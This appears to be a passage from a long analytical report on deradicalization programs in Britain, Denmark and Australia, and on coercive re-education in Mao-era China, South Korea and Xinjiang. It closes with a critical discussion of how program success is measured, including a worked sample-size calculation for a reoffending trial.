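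The evaluators sampled 70 people, 45 percent of those who had completed the program by the end of 2019, which implies a total of about 155. Three participants said in interviews that they had been anxious at first and valued their relationship with the facilitator. Staff reports covered 30 participants, five of them women. The women spoke of wanting freedoms that their families or communities had denied them, and this desire seemed to help them break with the people who had pushed them into extremism.

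At the end, staff write a report and ideally redo the participant's risk assessment. Participants get no promise of release, and those who refuse face no formal penalty. But terrorist prisoners have not qualified for automatic early release since 2020, and those who can still get out early must satisfy the Parole Board. A prisoner who refuses the program gives the board less evidence that he has changed.

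The Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which the Home Office started in October 2016, deals with ideology directly. Independent mentors and some prison chaplains provide theological and ideological sessions as well as practical support. The aim is for participants to stop terrorist activity and "move away from terrorist ideology and ways of thinking." The Home Office calls this change in thinking disengagement, but it is deradicalization in the terms introduced earlier.

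According to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025), which it updated in May 2026, the program is mandatory for "some individuals." It names the following groups:

- People subject to probation requirements. They risk recall to prison if they fail to engage with the program.
- People under Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which are civil restrictions on people whose risk the authorities cannot manage through prosecution. If the measures include the sessions as a condition, failure to attend can lead to prosecution.
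- People under Temporary Exclusion Orders, which the government imposes on those it reasonably suspects of terrorism-related activity abroad. The same rule applies to them.

The program has also run in prisons since December 2018, but this list does not include serving prisoners. People in the last two groups need not have been convicted of anything, so the government can require someone to discuss his ideology with a mentor on suspicion alone. The number of active participants rose from 63 in 2017/18 to 199 in 2025/26, though the Home Office warns that it has not always counted them in the same way.

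### Aarhus

The Aarhus model is the most informal of these programs. A parent, teacher or social worker who is worried about someone contacts the "info house," where police officers and city social workers assess the case together. Many reports turn out to be about only an argument at school or a new interest in religion. If the staff are worried, they invite the person to talk and may offer a mentor. The city has also offered help to people returning from Syria, while the police investigated them and referred those suspected of crimes for prosecution.

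Preben Bertelsen, a psychologist at Aarhus University, helped train the mentors. He argues that everyone needs certain skills to manage ordinary life, and that extremism appeals to people who feel shut out of it. Mentors therefore talk about exams, family quarrels and jobs as well as religion and foreign policy. Participants can keep strict religious or radical political views as long as they pursue them legally.

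In 2016 the American broadcaster NPR told the story of a teenager it called Jamal. After a heated class debate about Islam, his school reported him and police searched his family's home. They cleared him, but he missed his exams, grew angry and became close to friends who talked about jihad. Thorleif Link, an Aarhus police officer, phoned him, apologized for how the police had treated him and introduced him to a mentor, a Muslim lawyer. Jamal's case fits Kruglanski's theory well, since the humiliation came first and the apology gave him back some respect. But it is only one case, and journalists tend to choose stories that end well.

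People who complete the mentoring get no certificate or early release, only whatever help they received during it. People who refuse lose that help. The police may continue to watch them but cannot punish them for refusing.

### What Australian practitioners have learned

The Community Integration Support Program in the Australian state of Victoria combines religious teaching with much of the practical support found in the other programs. It began in 2010 and deals only with Islamist extremism. Its clients have a religious mentor from the Board of Imams Victoria and can get help from clinicians, a family support officer and a worker who prepares them for life after prison.

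Spaaij, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *An Evidence-Informed Theory of Change for Facilitating Disengagement from Violent Extremism*, interviewed 52 people, including 24 current or former clients, and examined assessments of 35 clients. They concluded that clients will gradually engage if trusted staff from a suitable background provide religious mentoring and practical support, and that over time clients build better relationships, cope better with problems and come to reject violence. Most of these clients had been in prison for terrorism, and the youngest had joined at 14.

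The interviews give some support to both theories. Several clients had joined to learn about Islam. One said, "Our teachers were YouTube," and another said the imams used some of the same sources as extremists but put them in better context. Others talked more about the relationship and wanted an imam who would treat them like a brother or a son. One client described his change by saying, "It's not really derad, it's you become a better Muslim."

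Some clients spent the first months, or even the first year, testing whether their mentor was sincere. Spaaij and colleagues found that most clients showed no substantial improvement until they had been in the program for at least three years. The Saudi course lasts only six weeks. But the study had no comparison group, and only 12 clients had four years of assessments. Victoria Police funded the study, and one of its authors belongs to the Board of Imams.

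Clients' ability to cope improved least, and after four years it had worsened in more of them than it had improved. The researchers suggest that extremist movements meet real needs, which people must then meet some other way. Some prisoners also struggle with serving long sentences for a cause they no longer believe in. If Kruglanski is right, we would expect such difficulties when people lose their source of significance before finding another.

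*Pathways to Change* (2026), a practitioner guide from the American research organization CNA, draws on the Australian findings to recommend involving families, keeping timelines flexible and working within a client's culture. Flexible timelines are hard to combine with supervision, though, because a client's probation may end before they slowly begin to change.

### Where help turns into pressure

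Most clients of these programs need the practical help, but it becomes pressure when officials can withdraw it or when a client must profess certain beliefs to get it. The Saudi payments to families kept children fed, but the program also made relatives answerable for detainees. When a detainee went home for a wedding or a funeral, three family members had to guarantee his return, and they would have taken his place in detention if he had run away. In Aarhus, by contrast, a young man can keep his mentor even if he still holds radical opinions.

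The British rules have a smaller version of the same problem. Someone under a Temporary Exclusion Order can meet his obligation by attending, even if he says very little, but someone on probation must "engage." An official therefore has to judge how he takes part, and saying very little may count against him.

Counselors often help make such judgments. Saudi clerics advise on release, British psychologists write reports on their participants, and in Victoria a panel of police, prison and program staff scores each client's ideology and identity. A man who has begun to doubt again may therefore hide it from the person best placed to help him. The Lower Saxony social worker who goes by David A. reduces this risk by starting work only after the verdict. A prison counselor usually can't wait, because the client's release may depend on their work together.

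## How did coercive re-education campaigns try to change political beliefs?

In the early 1950s, Chinese prison officials left much of the persuading to a prisoner's cellmates, who pressured him from morning to night, sometimes for years. South Korea spent decades pressing leftist prisoners to sign a renunciation of communism. In Xinjiang, from 2017, officials gave detainees points for improvement in their thinking. These governments wanted to change people's beliefs, but they accepted different things as proof of change.

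### A doctor in a Chinese prison

Lifton (1961), an American psychiatrist, interviewed forty Chinese and Western people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, one of the fullest accounts of thought reform. He found two elements wherever the Chinese Communist Party used it: confession, in which people expose and renounce their past, and re-education, which remakes them as Communists. The Party meant the program mainly for Chinese people and ran it in universities, offices and peasant organizations as well as prisons. Lifton met only people who had left China, so he may have missed those on whom it worked best.

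One of them, whom he calls Vincent, was a European doctor who had practiced in China for twenty years. When Vincent arrived in his cell, the other prisoners told him that the government never made a mistake, so he must be a spy, and for several hours they pressed him to confess. They called this a "struggle" and said they were helping him. That night a judge questioned him for ten hours. Vincent kept insisting he was innocent, so the judge had his arms handcuffed behind his back and then his ankles chained.

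In chains, Vincent had to eat like a dog, without using his hands, and other prisoners opened his trousers when he needed the toilet. They told him he was wearing the chains by choice, since he could confess whenever he liked. To get the chains removed, he invented an American spy ring and claimed to belong to it, but the judge asked for details, noticed contradictions and rejected the story. Vincent then recounted every conversation he could remember from his twenty years in China. The questioning and struggles went on for eight days and nights without sleep. By then he could not remember what he had said two minutes earlier, and he agreed to any number the judge suggested.

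Next he had to list everyone he knew in China, and under pressure the lists turned into denunciations. Lifton thinks denouncing friends bound prisoners more closely to their captors, because each denunciation made it harder to turn back.

About two months after Vincent's arrest, officials began teaching him to describe his life from "the people's standpoint." He had once mentioned the price of shoes and his trouble buying gasoline to a man who was friendly with an American military attaché. From the people's standpoint, this was economic intelligence. Once he started to talk this way, the judge had his chains taken off, gave him a chair and told him that the government regretted his difficulties. Vincent later denied something on three occasions, and each time he was chained again for two or three days.

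The teaching then took up ten to sixteen hours a day. The prisoners took turns reading aloud from Communist newspapers and books, and everyone had to give his opinion and criticize the others'. Vincent once asked why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, as the Soviet Union had. Another prisoner explained that Chinese capitalists had suffered under the imperialists too and could still reform. In theory Vincent could keep objecting until he was convinced, and even call in an inspector, but he accepted the answer because objecting for too long might have started another struggle.

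Agreement alone did not satisfy the officials. Vincent had to keep coming up with wrong thoughts for the group to correct. Reporting five or six made a good impression, and a man who had none to report for a week was considered to be resisting re-education. Cellmates also accused prisoners of "window dressing" if they seemed insincere. They analyzed daily life in the same way, telling Vincent that he had wasted the people's money when he dropped a plate and calling it "imperialistic expansion" when he took up too much room in his sleep.

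He rewrote his confession after a year and again in his third year, each time making it shorter and closer to real events. Finally he signed it in front of film cameras. A judge sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and the government expelled him. He told Lifton that he had come to hold a special kind of belief, in which "you are not absolutely convinced, but you accept it" to avoid trouble.

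### What made the method work, as far as it did

Besides relying on Communist doctrine, instructors turned prisoners' own ideals against them. One instructor asked a priest whether he believed in serving others, and the priest replied that this was his creed. The instructor then asked who had made his bed and swept his floor at the mission, and the answer was a servant. Lifton calls this technique "logical dishonoring" and considers it the most dangerous part of thought reform, because the guilt it produces is genuine.

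The instructor argued from the priest's own premises, as the Yemeni judge Hamoud al-Hitar did with his detainees. That is not coercive in itself, but the priest could not end the conversation, and he could hardly ask the instructor how well Party officials lived up to their creed.

In Lifton's account, officials alternated harsh treatment with sudden kindness, which did as much as the chains to make prisoners cooperate. One priest was called in on Christmas Day and found the judges smiling, with tea and cigarettes ready. They apologized for his treatment and asked only for a really good confession. A prisoner who has been close to collapse will do a great deal to keep this kindness, and he begins to help the officials reform him.

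The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers after their release from Chinese prison camps in Korea. He concluded that the Chinese had controlled the prisoners well but had little success converting them. Their captors got many of them to collaborate by breaking up the ties among them, but most who collaborated had not changed their politics.

*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) examined American civilians whom China had imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. A few came out insisting that they really were spies, although there was no evidence of it. "We are grateful for such light sentences," one said. The researchers interviewed fifteen former prisoners, whom they chose because they had either been strongly influenced or successfully resisted, so the sample cannot show how often the method worked.

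Schein explained the conversions in three stages, which he adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

- Unfreezing: pressure destroys a person's confidence in his old beliefs and in his idea of who he is, until he badly wants a way out.
- Changing: he adopts a new way of seeing his situation, often from someone in the same position, such as a cellmate who is further along.
- Refreezing: the new view settles in because it fits the rest of his personality and the people around him keep confirming it.

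Vincent's story fits this model fairly well. The chains and lack of sleep unfroze his old beliefs, and his cellmates supplied the new outlook. Toward the end, officials praised his attitude and let him teach French and medicine to others, which helped it settle. But refreezing requires being around people who share the new outlook. In Hong Kong, Vincent admitted his crimes one evening to a merchant he suspected of being a Communist, and the next morning he denied them in a letter to his wife.

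In thought reform, a prisoner's belief counted as corrected when he judged his own life by the Party's standard and convinced the judge and instructors that he meant it. Like the clerics in Saudi deradicalization programs, they could not observe conviction directly, so they had cellmates write down his words, movements and facial expressions, and the cell chief reported to them every day. Prisoners therefore carried out much of one another's re-education.

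An Italian priest whom Lifton calls Father Luca accused himself at enormous length, in speech and writing, over three and a half years. His accusations included a long invented story that he came to believe. His final confession was two short paragraphs about his relationship with another priest and his "illegal" church activities. Lifton thinks the officials had chosen these charges at the beginning. They could have convicted him on the first day, but they wanted him to accuse himself.

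### Japan's conversions and South Korea's signatures

Japan had developed a different method before the Second World War. Under a 1925 law, the government prosecuted communists, anarchists and Korean nationalists as threats to a national order centered on the emperor. Kim (2025) explains in *South Korea's Conversion Policy against Leftist Prisoners* that prosecutors could suspend the case against a suspect who showed that his thinking had changed. The Japanese called this change *tenko*, or conversion. When the communist leader Sano Manabu converted, the government presented it as a victory for the imperial system. A 1936 law let officials monitor political offenders after their release.

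Japanese justice officials considered offenders' beliefs corrected when they judged that the offenders had genuinely repented and renewed their loyalty to the emperor. Kim thinks the officials intended to return repentant offenders to society. Japan also used these policies in Korea, its colony, against people who wanted independence.

After Japan's defeat in 1945, police and prosecutors whom Japan had trained stayed in office in South Korea. The National Security Law of 1948 made it a crime to voice many kinds of opposition, and after a revision in 1949 the courts could send suspected leftists for re-education instead of releasing them. Officials sorted them into converted, semi-converted and unconverted. To monitor former leftists, officials also enrolled them in a National Guidance League, which was voluntary in theory. When the Korean War began in 1950, the state massacred League members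 along with other suspected leftists. The government evidently still feared people who had declared their conversion.

When leftist inmates tried to escape from Daejeon Prison in 1955, the authorities responded by demanding a written declaration of conversion from every leftist prisoner. They sorted the men into classes A, B and C by their willingness and put the least cooperative in solitary confinement. After General Park Chung-hee took power in a 1961 coup, the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) took over the program. It kept an "ideological trend card" on each inmate and sent relatives and clergy to persuade him. By 1970, more than 12,000 prisoners had reportedly declared their conversion and been released.

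From 1972 a prisoner had to sign a statement of regret for his past activities and an oath of allegiance to South Korea, according to The Korea Times (2011). Signing entitled him to basic privileges and made him eligible for parole and amnesty.

Refusing to convert became much more dangerous in the same year. The KCIA set up special task forces, which offered gang members inside the prisons a chance of parole for beating unconverted inmates. Kim reports that an estimated 60 percent of the remaining unconverted prisoners gave in between 1973 and 1975, the most violent period. Official records link the conversion effort to 77 deaths between 1966 and 1989, caused by torture, suicide, hunger strikes and forced feeding. The prisoners who gave in may have differed from those who didn't mainly in how much pain they could stand.

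Prisoners who refused to convert were held longer than others. Amnesty International's *Long-term prisoners still held under the National Security Law* (1998) lists 17 people who had been in prison for more than 28 years, one of them for 40. In 1992 Amnesty International had reported that ordinary prisoners with life sentences usually served 16 to 18 years, while unconverted prisoners could not apply for parole. It also believed that some of the unconverted might never have been communists or spies. Any who had not been could have gone free by expressing regret for things they had not done and renouncing opinions they had never held.

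Conditions were poor even without the beatings. One former prisoner described twelve men sharing a cell of less than 2.5 square meters in midsummer. Another said he saw the full moon once in 33 years.

Kim Sun-myung was still refusing to sign when he was released in 1995. His family came under so much pressure that his brother registered him as dead in 1968. His mother, in her nineties, learned that he was alive only on the day of his release. The Korea Times quotes a bitter complaint that "all he had to do was sign the form." Vincent's cellmates had made a similar point about his chains.

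Kim Sun-myung saw himself as a prisoner of war, so he did not think South Korea could ask him to change sides. Nearly 200 prisoners refused to the end, and many explained their refusal as a matter of conscience or dignity more than of politics. Whether a prisoner signed is therefore not good evidence of whether he believed in communism.

Kim argues that the South Korean government wanted the signatures because it was competing with North Korea over which system was better, and releasing even one unconverted prisoner would have looked like a defeat. Because it was at war with the North, the government had reasons to fear the prisoners who had been partisans or North Korean agents, but officials also extracted statements from dying men who were no danger to anyone. If Kim is right, the signatures were meant for an audience outside the prison, and the prisoners' actual opinions mattered less.

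This system treated a prisoner's beliefs as corrected once the prisoner had signed a paper that the KCIA and the prison authorities judged good enough. A UN committee later ruled against the system, which lasted well into South Korea's democratic period. After a declaration by the two Koreas in 2000, South Korea sent 63 unconverted former prisoners to the North, and Kim dates the legal end of conversion pledges to 2019. Ahn Hak-sop, on whose thinking the justice ministry had kept files since the 1950s, did not go. *After decades behind bars, N. Korea loyalists still seek repatriation* (Park, 2025) reports that in August 2025, aged 95, he walked to a bridge near the border holding a North Korean flag and demanded to go home.

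### Xinjiang: choosing whom to correct

Chinese and South Korean officials mostly dealt with people they had arrested as political enemies. In Xinjiang, officials searched the general population for people to re-educate. The Irish Times put the number detained at more than a million.

Xinjiang's regional legislature adopted a regulation on "de-extremification" on March 29, 2017, and it came into force three days later, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *China's Codification of Repression Continues with "De-Extremification Measures"* (2017). *Xinjiang implements China's first law to curb extremism*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, presents it as the country's first local law against extremism and explains that it defines fifteen behaviors as extremist, such as interfering with other people's religious freedom. Many of the others are common among observant Muslims. The law allows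 officials to punish these behaviors and to impose individual or group education.

Police also used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a data system that collects information on residents and flags people as suspicious. Leaked police bulletins described in Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* show that officials used it to select whole categories of residents for detention.

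A leaked spreadsheet from Karakax County shows the reasons officials recorded for interning people. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) reports that the spreadsheet covers 311 detainees and gives personal details on more than 3,000 people, or about nine others for each detainee. Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes some of the reasons: "His wife wore veils," "He prayed after each meal," and having one child more than the rules allowed. A neighbor or someone who had been in the house probably reported the prayers, since a computer is unlikely to have noticed them.

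The China Project's *'Re-education' camps in Xinjiang* reports that the most common reason for detention on the list was breaking family-planning rules, followed by religious practice. A Uyghur activist who checked the names found only three cases related to separatism. Having a third or fourth child is not a belief, and praying after meals doesn't show whether someone approves of violence. Officials therefore inferred dangerous beliefs from ordinary conduct and held people until satisfied that the beliefs were gone.

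### Xinjiang: points for thinking correctly

The clearest evidence of how the camps were supposed to work is a 2017 order that journalists obtained in a leak known as the China Cables. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, signed the order, the Autonomous Region Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission's *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers* (2017). In it, he called the detainees "students" and told staff to double-lock the doors of dormitories, corridors and floors, cover every classroom and dormitory with cameras, and place informers among the students. Each student was to have a fixed bed, classroom seat and place in line.

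Students' daily Mandarin lessons were to include de-extremification. They also studied law and job skills, and took weekly, monthly and seasonal tests. Staff were to hold individual conversations to track each student's thinking and encourage "repentance and confession." If a student had "vague understandings" or a negative attitude, several officials were to take charge of him at once.

Students earned points for "ideological transformation," studies and discipline, and their monthly totals affected rewards, punishments and family visits. To leave, students had to spend at least a year in the camp, earn the required score in each category and reach the least strict of the camp's three management areas. Their "problem" also had to be less serious than when they arrived, and there could be no "other circumstances," a condition officials could interpret as they liked.

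Party officials judged whether a detainee met the conditions for release. A team under the camp's Party secretary wrote an assessment and checked whether the police data platform had flagged anything new. According to Amnesty International's *The process of being released from an internment camp*, the case then went up through three more groups of officials before local Party leaders made the final decision. Zhu's order mentions no court and no right of appeal.

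Test scores, especially in Mandarin, were the main basis for deciding whether a student had finished. A devout Uyghur who was good at languages could do well without changing his beliefs, and an elderly farmer who had never held an extreme opinion might struggle for years. Ideological transformation was scored separately, but the order gives no method for measuring it. Staff presumably judged it by what people said and how obediently they behaved.

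The order is a plan, and the camps may not all have followed it. Former detainees have described a less systematic release process. One man told Amnesty International that officials released twelve people on the day he was released, all of them Kazakhs, and said only that their time was up. Amnesty International's *Former detainees' experiences of the release process before being sent home* adds that people held for religious reasons generally started in the stricter areas, so they would have taken longer to qualify for release.

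The program continued after people left the camp. Graduates received three to six months of intensive job training, and officials were then supposed to place them in work and monitor them for another year. Others went to prison instead. Zenz wrote in a submission to the German parliament that reports of camp inmates receiving prison sentences, often long ones, accumulated from 2019.

### The Chinese government's account

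Beijing at first denied that the camps existed. It began calling them voluntary vocational training only after satellite photographs and testimony from former detainees made the denial untenable, according to the Guardian's *'Allow no escapes'*. According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project's summary, the government's March 2019 white paper justifies the policy by listing attacks it attributes to terrorists and separatists, and it distinguishes Islam from religious extremism. The attacks were a real concern, but the Karakax list suggests that local officials did not keep to that distinction.

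When the order leaked, the Chinese embassy in London called it "pure fabrication" and said that the centers fully guaranteed trainees' personal freedom. The ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published it, replied that former detainees had corroborated the contents. The embassy's denial is hard to believe given their testimony and the order's rules against escaping during toilet breaks, which a voluntary school would have little need for.

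In October 2018, Xinjiang's regional legislature revised its de-extremification regulation. The European Union's *Declaración UE sobre Xinjiang* (2018) criticized the revision and cited credible reports of mass detention in political re-education camps. In August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and discriminatory and might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that assessment.

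### What the three campaigns shared

None of these campaigns gave people a date when they could go home without changing. Vincent learned his sentence on the day he finished serving it, and Lifton thinks the timing of Westerners' release depended more on international politics than on their progress. South Korean prisoners did receive sentences, but a 1975 law let the state keep holding the unconverted after they had served them. In Xinjiang, detention had a minimum of one year and no maximum. Unlike an ordinary convict, a person in one of these systems could not count on being released if he kept his opinions to himself and waited, so he had a strong reason to start agreeing.

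People also had to profess the approved belief. Silence, which satisfies most governments that suppress an opinion, was not enough, and neither was good behavior. Vincent's cellmates treated his silence as resistance, a South Korean prisoner could follow every prison rule for thirty years and still lose his parole for not signing, and Zhu's staff were to work on students whose attitude was merely vague. People often had to make false statements of fact as well as profess opinions. Vincent had to say that he was a spy, and some of the South Koreans would have had to express regret for communist beliefs they may never have held. Someone who has said such things in public, or denounced his friends, has something to lose by taking them back.

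Finally, the authorities tried to control everything the person heard, which Lifton calls "milieu control." In prison, Vincent read about the Soviet Union's butter and meat and could not check what he read. Soon after his release, another foreigner told him about food rationing in China, and he began to wonder what was true. The South Korean prisons were less successful at this. In the 1950s, inmates in Seoul and Daejeon secretly organized their own political lessons, and the authorities relied more on solitary confinement and, later, violence. Having comrades who agreed with them may have helped some of those men hold out.

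Detainees in Xinjiang could not have phones, but Zhu's order allowed them a weekly call and a monthly video meeting with their families, which he hoped would reassure both sides. The order also required staff to watch for "ideological problems" after each conversation and give guidance promptly.

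## How is success measured, and what do the measurements show?

People who run these programs commonly judge whether they work by counting how many participants return to extremism, asking participants about their attitudes, having professionals rate how dangerous each one is, or counting how many finish the program or declare that they have changed. Each method misses something important, partly because the field has never agreed on what counts as success.

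Horgan and Braddock wrote in 2010 that there was no consensus on what it meant to reform a terrorist. There was still little consensus in 2026, when Maiberg's *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* reported on interviews with 12 practitioners from Europe and North America. Two counted it as a success if a client turned up and stayed. Others wanted clients to give up extremist thinking, while one thought a client could finish successfully without changing his views.

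Practitioners also disagreed about what counts as failure. One who works with young people called it a failure that several of them had gone to Syria in 2015 despite the staff's efforts. Another had a client who went to Syria but did not consider it a failure, because the parents had asked for help too late. A program that adopted the most generous of these definitions could report that nearly everyone succeeds. According to Maiberg, only about half of practitioners measure progress with standard tools or criteria they set in advance.

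### Counting the people who go back

Reoffending rates depend on whether someone notices an offense and on which offenses someone decides to count, even though reoffending looks like the most objective measure because it concerns what people do.

EXIT-Germany reports 16 relapses in 884 cases between 2000 and April 2022, or 1.8 percent. From Wichmann's account, the count seems to cover former clients who came to the attention of the police units that handle political crime, including any who had moved on to Islamism or the far left. He doesn't describe the method. The count would miss a client who went back to his old friends but broke no law, or one whose offense the police never connected with politics. If EXIT had missed 30 relapses over those 22 years, the true rate would be 5.2 percent. The 884 cases also include people who had only recently called and had little time to relapse.

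Whether 1.8 percent is low depends on how many people would have gone back without EXIT's help. For comparison, government figures for England and Wales show that six of the 196 terrorist offenders released from prison between 2013 and 2019, about 3 percent, were convicted of another terrorism offense. The researcher Thomas Renard found that under 5 percent of the jihadist convicts he studied in Belgium returned to terrorism.

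Neither figure is a reoffending rate for untreated people, since some of the British prisoners had taken part in programs, and an estimate for people who had no help is hard to find. The comparison with EXIT is also imprecise, because many of its clients were never terrorists. Still, the figures suggest that most convicted terrorists do not reoffend in a way that the authorities detect, with or without counseling. A program that had no effect could therefore truthfully report that about 97 percent of its graduates stayed out of terrorism.

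### Why a trial would need thousands of people

The obvious way to measure a program's effect is to compare its participants with similar people who did not take part. Suppose that 3 percent of the untreated group reoffend and the program lowers this to 2 percent, a reduction of a third that most governments would welcome. With 100 people in each group, though, the expected result is three reoffenders against two, and one arrest more or less could erase the difference.

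Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (this is called the power of a trial) and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,820

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The second bracket measures how much the two rates would vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference between them. The formula divides by the square of this difference, so a small effect makes the required number very large.

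The trial would need about 7,640 people in all, and researchers would compare roughly 115 relapses with 76. EXIT takes on about 30 new cases a year, so it would need about 250 years to recruit enough people. England and Wales released 56 terrorist prisoners in the year to September 2021, according to Home Office figures quoted by Keane and colleagues. At that rate, recruitment would take more than 130 years. A program that halved the reoffending rate would be easier to detect, but a trial would still need about 1,530 people in each group.

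Follow-up also takes time, because some people relapse years after they leave prison. A researcher who stops checking after twelve months will miss them.

Reoffending rates can show that a single national program is a disaster, but they can't distinguish a good program from a mediocre one. Pooling data from several countries doesn't help, because they don't all count the same thing as reoffending.

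### Counting those who leave

Exit Sweden has reported the most impressive completion figures. Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention evaluated it in 2001, and *Vägen tillbaka*, a Swedish government paper from the same year, summarizes the results. From mid-1998 to April 2001, 133 people who wanted to leave the white-power movement asked Exit for help. By Exit's own count, 125 of them (94 percent) had left.

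Half of the 133 had criminal convictions, and another quarter admitted to crimes for which they had not been convicted. Those who left said they had also stopped offending and abusing alcohol or drugs, which the evaluators accepted without checking. The evaluators interviewed 14 people who had left, according to the government paper, or 17, according to Bjørgo and Carlsson (2005), and the interviewees said Exit's help had been decisive. The evaluators criticized Exit's management and high staff turnover but called its work successful.

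There was no comparison group, and the people interviewed were satisfied former clients. The larger problem is that anyone who calls an exit program has already started to leave. Tore Bjørgo, who helped start the Norwegian project, wrote in *Exit Neo-Nazism* (2002) that most members of racist groups leave sooner or later. He still thought it was important to get them out early, before they hurt someone or absorbed the ideology.

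Norway's parent groups have a similar record. About 130 parents, who together had 100 children in the racist scene, joined such groups between 1995 and mid-2000. By the end of that period, only about ten of the children were still involved. Bjørgo and Carlsson write that many of the roughly 90 who left did so for other reasons, but they are sure that the groups made a decisive difference in many cases.

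Studying more participants would not solve this problem. If people who want to leave are more likely to volunteer, a study of 10,000 volunteers will be just as misleading as a study of 100. Researchers could avoid it by randomly choosing which callers get help, but few would want to turn away someone whose former friends are threatening to kill him.

The consulting firm Ramboll evaluated Exit Sweden nearly two decades after the first evaluation. Its *Utvärdering av Exit* (2020) found that most clients had already left their movement when they first got in touch, so Exit spent most of its effort on their thinking. Ramboll also asked whether people leave sooner with Exit's help, which is a better question than whether they leave. It estimated that a person's year in a violent extremist movement costs society about a million kronor on average, and calculated that Exit's public grant would be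 justified if at least eight people a year left a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

Ramboll judged that Exit helped enough people to justify its funding. But Exit had no routine for following up with its clients, so the consultants relied on interviews and earlier research, and they admitted that its effectiveness was hard to assess.

Completion is an even worse measure when participation is compulsory. By this measure, South Korea's prisons, with their thousands of declared conversions, would look more successful than any voluntary program.

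### Asking people what they think

Everyone in a study can answer a questionnaire, so researchers can detect a change in a few hundred people more easily than with reoffending figures. In the best-known example, *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) compared former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka's full rehabilitation program with others who received a minimal version.

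Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* describes a study in which 490 detainees had the full program and 111 had a minimal one. At the start and end of a year they answered questions, including five about support for violent extremism and 11 about feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell further among detainees in the full program. In a second study, members the government had released expressed less extremism than comparable people in the community.

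The researchers, including Arie Kruglanski, concluded that the program worked by giving people other ways to earn significance, which is Kruglanski's theory. Their first study is stronger than most in this field because it had a comparison group. If everyone's views had simply softened as the war receded, both groups should have changed by about the same amount.

That argument holds only if the groups were alike at the beginning and the detainees answered honestly. The setting strongly discouraged honesty, because the government was holding these people without trial and asking, in effect, whether they still supported its enemy. Detainees in both groups knew which answer was safe, but those who had spent a year in the full program had more contact with staff and so more chances to learn what staff liked to hear.

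The second study has a related problem, because people recently released from detention have more reason to be careful with a stranger's questionnaire than neighbors who were never detained. Lower extremism among released members could mean that they had changed or that they had learned to be cautious. Researchers who study conversations with AI also rely on self-reported beliefs, but their participants aren't seeking release from detention.

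After the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka killed more than 250 people, one of the researchers, Jocelyn Bélanger, recommended the program as a model for dealing with Islamist extremism, writing that "one of the world's best blueprints for deradicalization was actually written at home." Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program* calls this picture "controversial, to say the least." Reports of torture in the wider detention system also make it harder to believe that anyone inside could answer freely.

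The former Tigers also no longer had an army to rejoin, so their later behavior can add only limited evidence to the questionnaires. For the same reason, Sri Lanka is a doubtful guide to a country where the movement is still recruiting.

### Asking the professionals

British evaluators have tried not to rely on participants' own answers. Keane and colleagues studied 70 people who completed the Healthy Identity Intervention, a voluntary one-to-one program in prisons and probation, between 2012 and 2019. They collected records from each person's time in the program and from the six months before and after it.

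The study's main measure was the Extremism Risk Guidance 22+, a framework in which an assessor uses professional judgment to rate an offender's engagement with an extremist cause, intent to cause harm and capability to do so. Ratings of engagement and intent fell significantly after the program. Capability changed least, as one would expect, because it depends on things like skills, contacts and criminal history, which the program does not aim to change.

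Keane and colleagues also looked at a statistical risk score, which the prison service calculates for all adult offenders from facts such as age and previous convictions. The score did not change. This did not surprise them, because the prison service built the score from the records of ordinary offenders, and about half of their sample had no previous convictions.

For a third measure, the researchers wrote their own list of 43 behavioral signs and had coders look for them in case files and prison intelligence. Signs of harmful intent became less common and signs of coping skills more common, but disillusionment with extremism and changes in identity showed no significant improvement. Most participants had little room to improve on these, since 52 of the 70 had already begun to disengage before the program. Another 17 had shown no sign of disengaging before their first assessment. Nine of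 these showed evidence of disillusionment after the program but not before it, though for six of them it was only "limited."

Those nine may be the most interesting participants, because the program apparently reached them before they had started to leave. But nine people are very few, and without a control group, nobody can tell what they would have done without the program. Many participants had also completed courses that dealt directly with ideology, and some had done other programs. Keane and colleagues call their findings "indicative," which seems right.

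Ratings have the same weakness as the impressions of the Saudi clerics who advised on release. An assessor lowers a participant's rating once convinced that the participant has changed. The assessors generally knew who had finished the program, and the closing reports were written by facilitators who had spent months with the participant. Facilitators recorded some progress in 28 of the 29 reports the researchers analyzed. They may well have been right, but they would probably have wanted to write something encouraging anyway.

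The behavioral list is better in this respect because it drew partly on prison intelligence, which can include things the participant did not intend staff to know. Nobody has yet checked whether a drop in any of these ratings predicts less terrorism, and checking would be very hard because so few people reoffend.

### What the reviews conclude

Maiberg argues that there is no solid evidence that deradicalization programs work, although she cites research by Morrison and colleagues suggesting that participants generally get some benefit. She also quotes a terrorism scholar who told her in 2018 that people who claim success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about." She warns that relying on vague or untested assumptions could radicalize people further.

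In *Protocol*, Valdebenito and Eisner (2025), two criminologists at Cambridge, plan a more ambitious attempt, which will pool the results of studies of programs against violent radicalization. They will count an intervention as successful if it weakens extremist beliefs, reduces violent intentions or actions, keeps people at risk from becoming radicalized, or helps people leave. This broad definition is a sensible way to include as many studies as possible, but a program could count as successful if it changed opinions without affecting violence, or stopped violence without changing opinions. The overall result will be much more informative if they report belief and conduct separately.

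Many programs aim only at disengagement. Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025) write in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* that programs for people already involved in violent extremism try only "in some cases" to make them give up an extremist identity. It would be unfair to call the other programs failures just because their graduates kept their politics.

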